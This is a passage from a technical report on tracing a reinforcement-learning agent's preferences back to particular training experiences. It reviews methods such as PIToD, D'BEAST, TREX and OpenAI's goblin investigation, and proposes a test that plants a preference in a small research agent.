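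Hiraoka and colleagues also repaired poorly trained agents by using masks to switch off the networks tied to the most harmful group of experiences. On Hopper, a one-legged body, the average return in the two worst of ten trials rose from about 1,000 to over 3,000. But the method picks the best of about 125 half-sized agents, which could raise the return even if the masks contained no information about harmful experiences. A control with masks unrelated to any group would show how much of the gain came from picking the best agent.

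In their most relevant test, they introduced a known cause by reversing the reward and multiplying it by 100 for 5,000 steps, halfway through training the agent on each of eight simulated control tasks. These steps strongly influenced the accuracy of predicted rewards in seven of the eight tasks, but a cause this extreme is easy to find. The steps also appeared to make some of the agent's estimates less biased, so corrupted data can look helpful if the target is badly chosen.

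Developers can't apply PIToD to an agent they have already trained. The masks also change how the agent learns, so the estimates may not describe an agent trained without them. Two random masks match on about half of the networks, so switching off one group also removes part of the others' influence.

### Replaying a driving agent's log

For a simple enough agent, developers can calculate the effect of removing an update exactly, provided the rest of the log stays fixed. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, do this for a simulated car whose policy is a table. For each combination of situation and action, the table holds a value Q, the expected future reward. Each recorded step changes one entry:

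new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next situation − old Q)

where α is the step size and γ discounts later rewards. If the step ended the episode, the program leaves out the term for the next situation.

A "bad experience" is a recorded step with an event such as a collision, leaving the road or failing to yield. The researchers replay the log from the same initial table under three conditions. FULL keeps every update and reproduces the trained table exactly, SKIP omits the bad experiences, and NEUTRALIZE keeps them but removes their penalties.

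The car learned in six stages of increasing difficulty. In three of them, the conditions differed by at most two of 40 test starts. In the other three, the car reached its goal from the following number of starts:

| Stage | FULL | SKIP | NEUTRALIZE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

Removing only the penalty from a bad experience often did more damage than removing the whole experience, because the car still learned from any other reward the bad action had earned. But bad experiences made up 14% to 32% of the updates in each stage, and Irfan and colleagues did not remove an equal number of ordinary updates for comparison, so some of the damage may come from the number of updates they changed.

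They also examined 47 single decisions made shortly before SKIP or NEUTRALIZE failed. For each, they looked for the smallest group of bad experiences whose removal or neutralisation changed the trained agent's choice. They found such a group every time, and in 46 cases the agent switched to the failing policy's action. For 25 decisions, removing or neutralising one experience was enough to change the choice.

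In one example, the trained agent braked and steered left instead of accelerating straight ahead, because going straight had once taken it off the road. With that experience, the value of braking left was 6.14 higher than that of going straight. With the experience but without its penalty, the difference was 0.48. Without the experience altogether, it was −1.49, so the agent would have gone straight. The penalty accounts for 5.66 of the total effect of 7.63, and the other 1.97 comes from the rest of the reward and the end of the episode.

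Removing random bad experiences from other situations never changed a choice, but this is a weak control because most entries in a table have nothing to do with the decision. A stronger control removed ordinary experiences of the same action in the same situation, and changed 6 of the 26 decisions that had such experiences. Many choices in the full task were nearly tied, which may be why removing such small groups of experiences could reverse them. Each stage had only one training run.

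Separating an experience from its penalty would also be useful for research agents, but the method needs adapting. In a policy-gradient update, the advantage multiplies an episode's entire contribution to the gradient, so setting it to zero is the same as skipping the episode. Developers would instead replace a faulty grade with a fair one and recalculate the group's advantages. In the first worked example, p was 0.519 after the update with the crashed run D and 0.500 without it. If a rerun of D on a working disk earned 0.9, using that grade would give 0.494. Comparing 0.519 with 0.500 shows the effect of learning from D at all, while comparing 0.519 with 0.494 shows the effect of the disk fault.

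### Which counterfactual each method answers

| Method | What it takes away | What the changed agent learns from | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deshmukh and colleagues | A cluster of runs | The rest of a fixed dataset | Would an agent trained on the rest choose differently? |
| PIToD | 5,000 consecutive steps | The recorded log, in the networks that did not train on those steps | How would those networks perform alone? |
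| D'BEAST, SKIP | Chosen updates | The rest of the log | Would this log without those updates lead to another choice? |
| D'BEAST, NEUTRALIZE | Penalties only | The whole log with changed rewards | Did the choice depend on the penalties? |
| TREX | A cluster of behaviour | Runs sampled from the finished agent | Would an imitator balance its goals differently? |

None of these methods lets the changed agent collect new data. For an offline agent that doesn't matter, because its choices never affected its training data. The car in *D'BEAST* chose many of its own actions during training, so the results describe training on an edited log, not what the car would have done with a different history. PIToD has the same limit because the whole agent, including the networks that trained on a group, collected all the later steps.

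*TREX* is the furthest removed from the agent's training history. Rajapakse and colleagues sample 25 runs per setting from a finished agent, train an imitator on them, and then train more imitators, each with one cluster of runs left out. An overseer who has the agent but no training log could use this method, but the behaviour that shapes the imitator may not be what originally shaped the agent.

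### OpenAI's account of its models' goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an odd habit in the company's models to a reward on their own outputs. The models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

The first clue came from comparing users. Responses in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, which works out to nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest.

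OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for the outputs with these words. Comparing outputs for the same task was a good choice because it removes differences in how hard or whimsical the tasks were. If the reward had been unrelated to these words, about half of the datasets would have shown this pattern by chance, but OpenAI's account doesn't include the number of datasets or the size of the differences.

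During training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it, which OpenAI takes as evidence that the habit spread from one setting to the other. Many examples used for later fine-tuning contained the same words. OpenAI suggests a feedback loop in which the reward made creature words more common, and training on the model's own outputs then strengthened the habit.

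This explanation is plausible, but the account describes no run in which OpenAI removed only the reward and trained again. Something else in training could have raised both curves together. It is also unclear how much the reward and the reused outputs each contributed. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. That model mentioned creatures even more often than GPT-5.4. The account gives no results from a model trained entirely after the fix.

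A controlled test would resemble NEUTRALIZE. Developers would keep the outputs with creatures, remove their extra reward and retrain. In a second run, they could keep the extra reward and remove only the reused outputs.

### No study of research preferences yet

A brief literature search in October 2026 found no study that traces a research preference to an agent's own experiments. The closest matches explain what an agent did during a run, not how training shaped it. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) displays the directions an agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, and its reasons. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) links an agent's actions to earlier material in the visible history, but cautions that these links "do not establish causal mechanisms within the acting model". Either tool could help an overseer understand a suspicious episode, but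 neither would show whether the episode had changed the agent's weights in a way that affected its later behavior.

### A proposed test with a planted preference

The following proposed design would give a small research agent a preference with a known cause, then test whether attribution finds that cause.

1. **Train the agent.** A small language model proposes experiments for 48 rounds of 64 episodes, or 3,072 in total. On each task it chooses between an ablation and a large run, and each experiment takes about one GPU-minute. Normally the two options earn the same grade on average.
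2. **Plant the preference.** In rounds 5 to 8, a program randomly picks 48 large runs and makes them crash with a simulated disk error. A second agent trains without this sabotage. The developers adjust the number of crashes in pilot runs until the two agents' margins differ by at least 0.5.
3. **Hide the cause.** Someone outside the analysis keeps the list of sabotaged runs. The log also contains ordinary crashes with similar error messages.
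4. **Rank the episodes.** The analysts score all 3,072 episodes, using half of the matched pairs as the target, and submit their ranking before they see the list.
5. **Remove groups.** The developers prepare four versions of the log: complete, without the 48 top-ranked episodes from rounds 5 to 8, without 48 random episodes from the same rounds, and without the 48 sabotaged runs.
6. **Retrain.** They return to the checkpoint before round 5 and train on each version with eight seeds. They do this once on the recorded log to the end, and once on the recorded log up to round 8, after which the agent collects its own data.
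7. **Compare.** They measure f on the other half of the matched pairs, along with the average grade on ordinary tasks.

The removed episodes come from four early rounds because once an agent collects new data, the recorded later episodes, such as those from round 30, no longer exist and can't be removed. The test therefore measures how later experiments respond only from round 9 onwards.

A random group of 48 episodes would contain about nine of the sabotaged runs, since 48 of the 256 episodes in those rounds were sabotaged. The analysts should also try two rankings that need very little computation. One ranks episodes by how well they match words such as "large run" and "crash", and the other ranks large runs by advantage, most negative first. An influence method that can't beat the second ranking isn't worth the extra computation for this kind of preference.

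Removing the sabotaged runs shows how large an effect any attribution method could be expected to achieve. If removing them barely lowers the margin on the recorded log but lowers it a lot with new data, the crashes affected the margin mainly through the agent's later choices. If removing the top-ranked group lowers the margin as much, even though the group contains few sabotaged runs, either the ranking has identified other episodes that supported the preference or the removal has damaged the agent. The average grade should show whether the agent was damaged.

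After each removal, the developers should recalculate the group's advantages. In the first worked example, cancelling only D's own push would leave p at 0.505 instead of 0.500, so about a quarter of D's effect would remain.

With eight seeds per version and a standard deviation of 0.2 between seeds, the difference between two versions has a standard error of 0.2 × √(2/8) = 0.1, so an effect of 0.5 would be easy to detect. The four versions with new data need 32 runs of 40 rounds each, or 81,920 experiments and about 1,400 GPU-hours, not counting the training itself. The first test should use very small experiments, because the same number could take 273,000 GPU-hours at the limit Si and colleagues set, which is 25 minutes on eight GPUs per experiment.

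A harder version would lower the grade of every large run in rounds 5 to 8 by 0.05, as a slightly biased grader might. There would be no dramatic crashes, and removing all the large runs would remove much more than the bias, so the developers would restore the correct grades instead.

### Why the two kinds of retraining can differ

A variant of the test should make large runs slightly better than ablations, so that an agent that keeps trying them can recover from the early crashes. The single-weight agent shows what to expect. Suppose that early crashes raised its log-odds of choosing an ablation to 3, and that without them the log-odds would be 0. For the next 40 rounds, large runs earn 0.25 more than ablations. The step size is 1, the groups are large, and the advantages are relative to the group. Each round then changes the log-odds on average by

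−0.25 × p(1 − p)

where p is the probability of an ablation for the agent that collected the data. After 40 rounds, the results are:

| Agent | Log-odds | Chance of choosing an ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the crashes | 2.42 | 92% |
| Without the crashes, on the recorded log | −0.58 | 36% |
| Without the crashes, with new data | −1.86 | 13% |

The original agent rarely tried large runs, so its log has little evidence for them, and an agent retrained on that log learns no faster than the original did. An agent that collects its own data tries both options and learns much faster. Retraining on the recorded log therefore gets the direction of the effect right here but understates its size, at −3.00 instead of −4.28.

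### Records to keep

For these tests, developers should store the following from the start of training:

| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints, with the optimiser's state | Restarting just before a removed episode |
| The contents and order of every batch | Repeating the training on the recorded log |
| The grades of each whole group, and the advantages | Recalculating advantages after a removal or a new grade |
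| The probability of every action, from the program that generated it | Limiting updates correctly and reweighting later choices |
| Random seeds and software versions | Separating the effect of a removal from chance |
| The grader's version, instructions and raw output | Grading new episodes by the same standard as old ones |
| The full text, code and error messages of each episode | Reading and rerunning suspicious experiments |

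The optimiser's state is easy to overlook, but a checkpoint without Adam's record of past gradients would not resume the same training run. Algorithms such as PPO also need the original action probabilities to limit each update.

Before removing anything, the developers should replay the complete log and check that the preference returns. Irfan and colleagues could reproduce their table exactly, but a language model trained on many GPUs will probably differ slightly each time. A removal test can't detect effects smaller than that difference.

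### Three strengths of claim

The weakest useful claim is a **lead from scores**. If many large runs that crashed rank near the top, the overseer can report that these crashes may have contributed to the preference and should be tested. The reward comparison in OpenAI's investigation is also a lead, though a strong one, because it identifies a specific reward and how it could have affected training.

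The next level, **confirmation on the fixed log**, requires the developers to remove the suspected group, retrain with several seeds and find a larger fall in f than after removing comparable random groups. They can then claim that training on this log without those episodes produces a weaker preference. This claim concerns only the replay effect. *D'BEAST* reaches this level for single decisions by a simple agent, though with one training run per stage instead of several seeds.

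The strongest evidence comes from **confirmation with new data collection**, in which the retrained agents choose their own later experiments. If the preference is also weaker in this test, the developers can claim that learning from the removed episodes made it more likely to form. That claim still describes an average over runs and doesn't prove that the original agent would have turned out differently.

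If the test on the fixed log shows no effect from removing an early episode, the developers should still run the test with new data before ruling that episode out, because the episode may have affected the agent's preferences mainly by changing its later choices.
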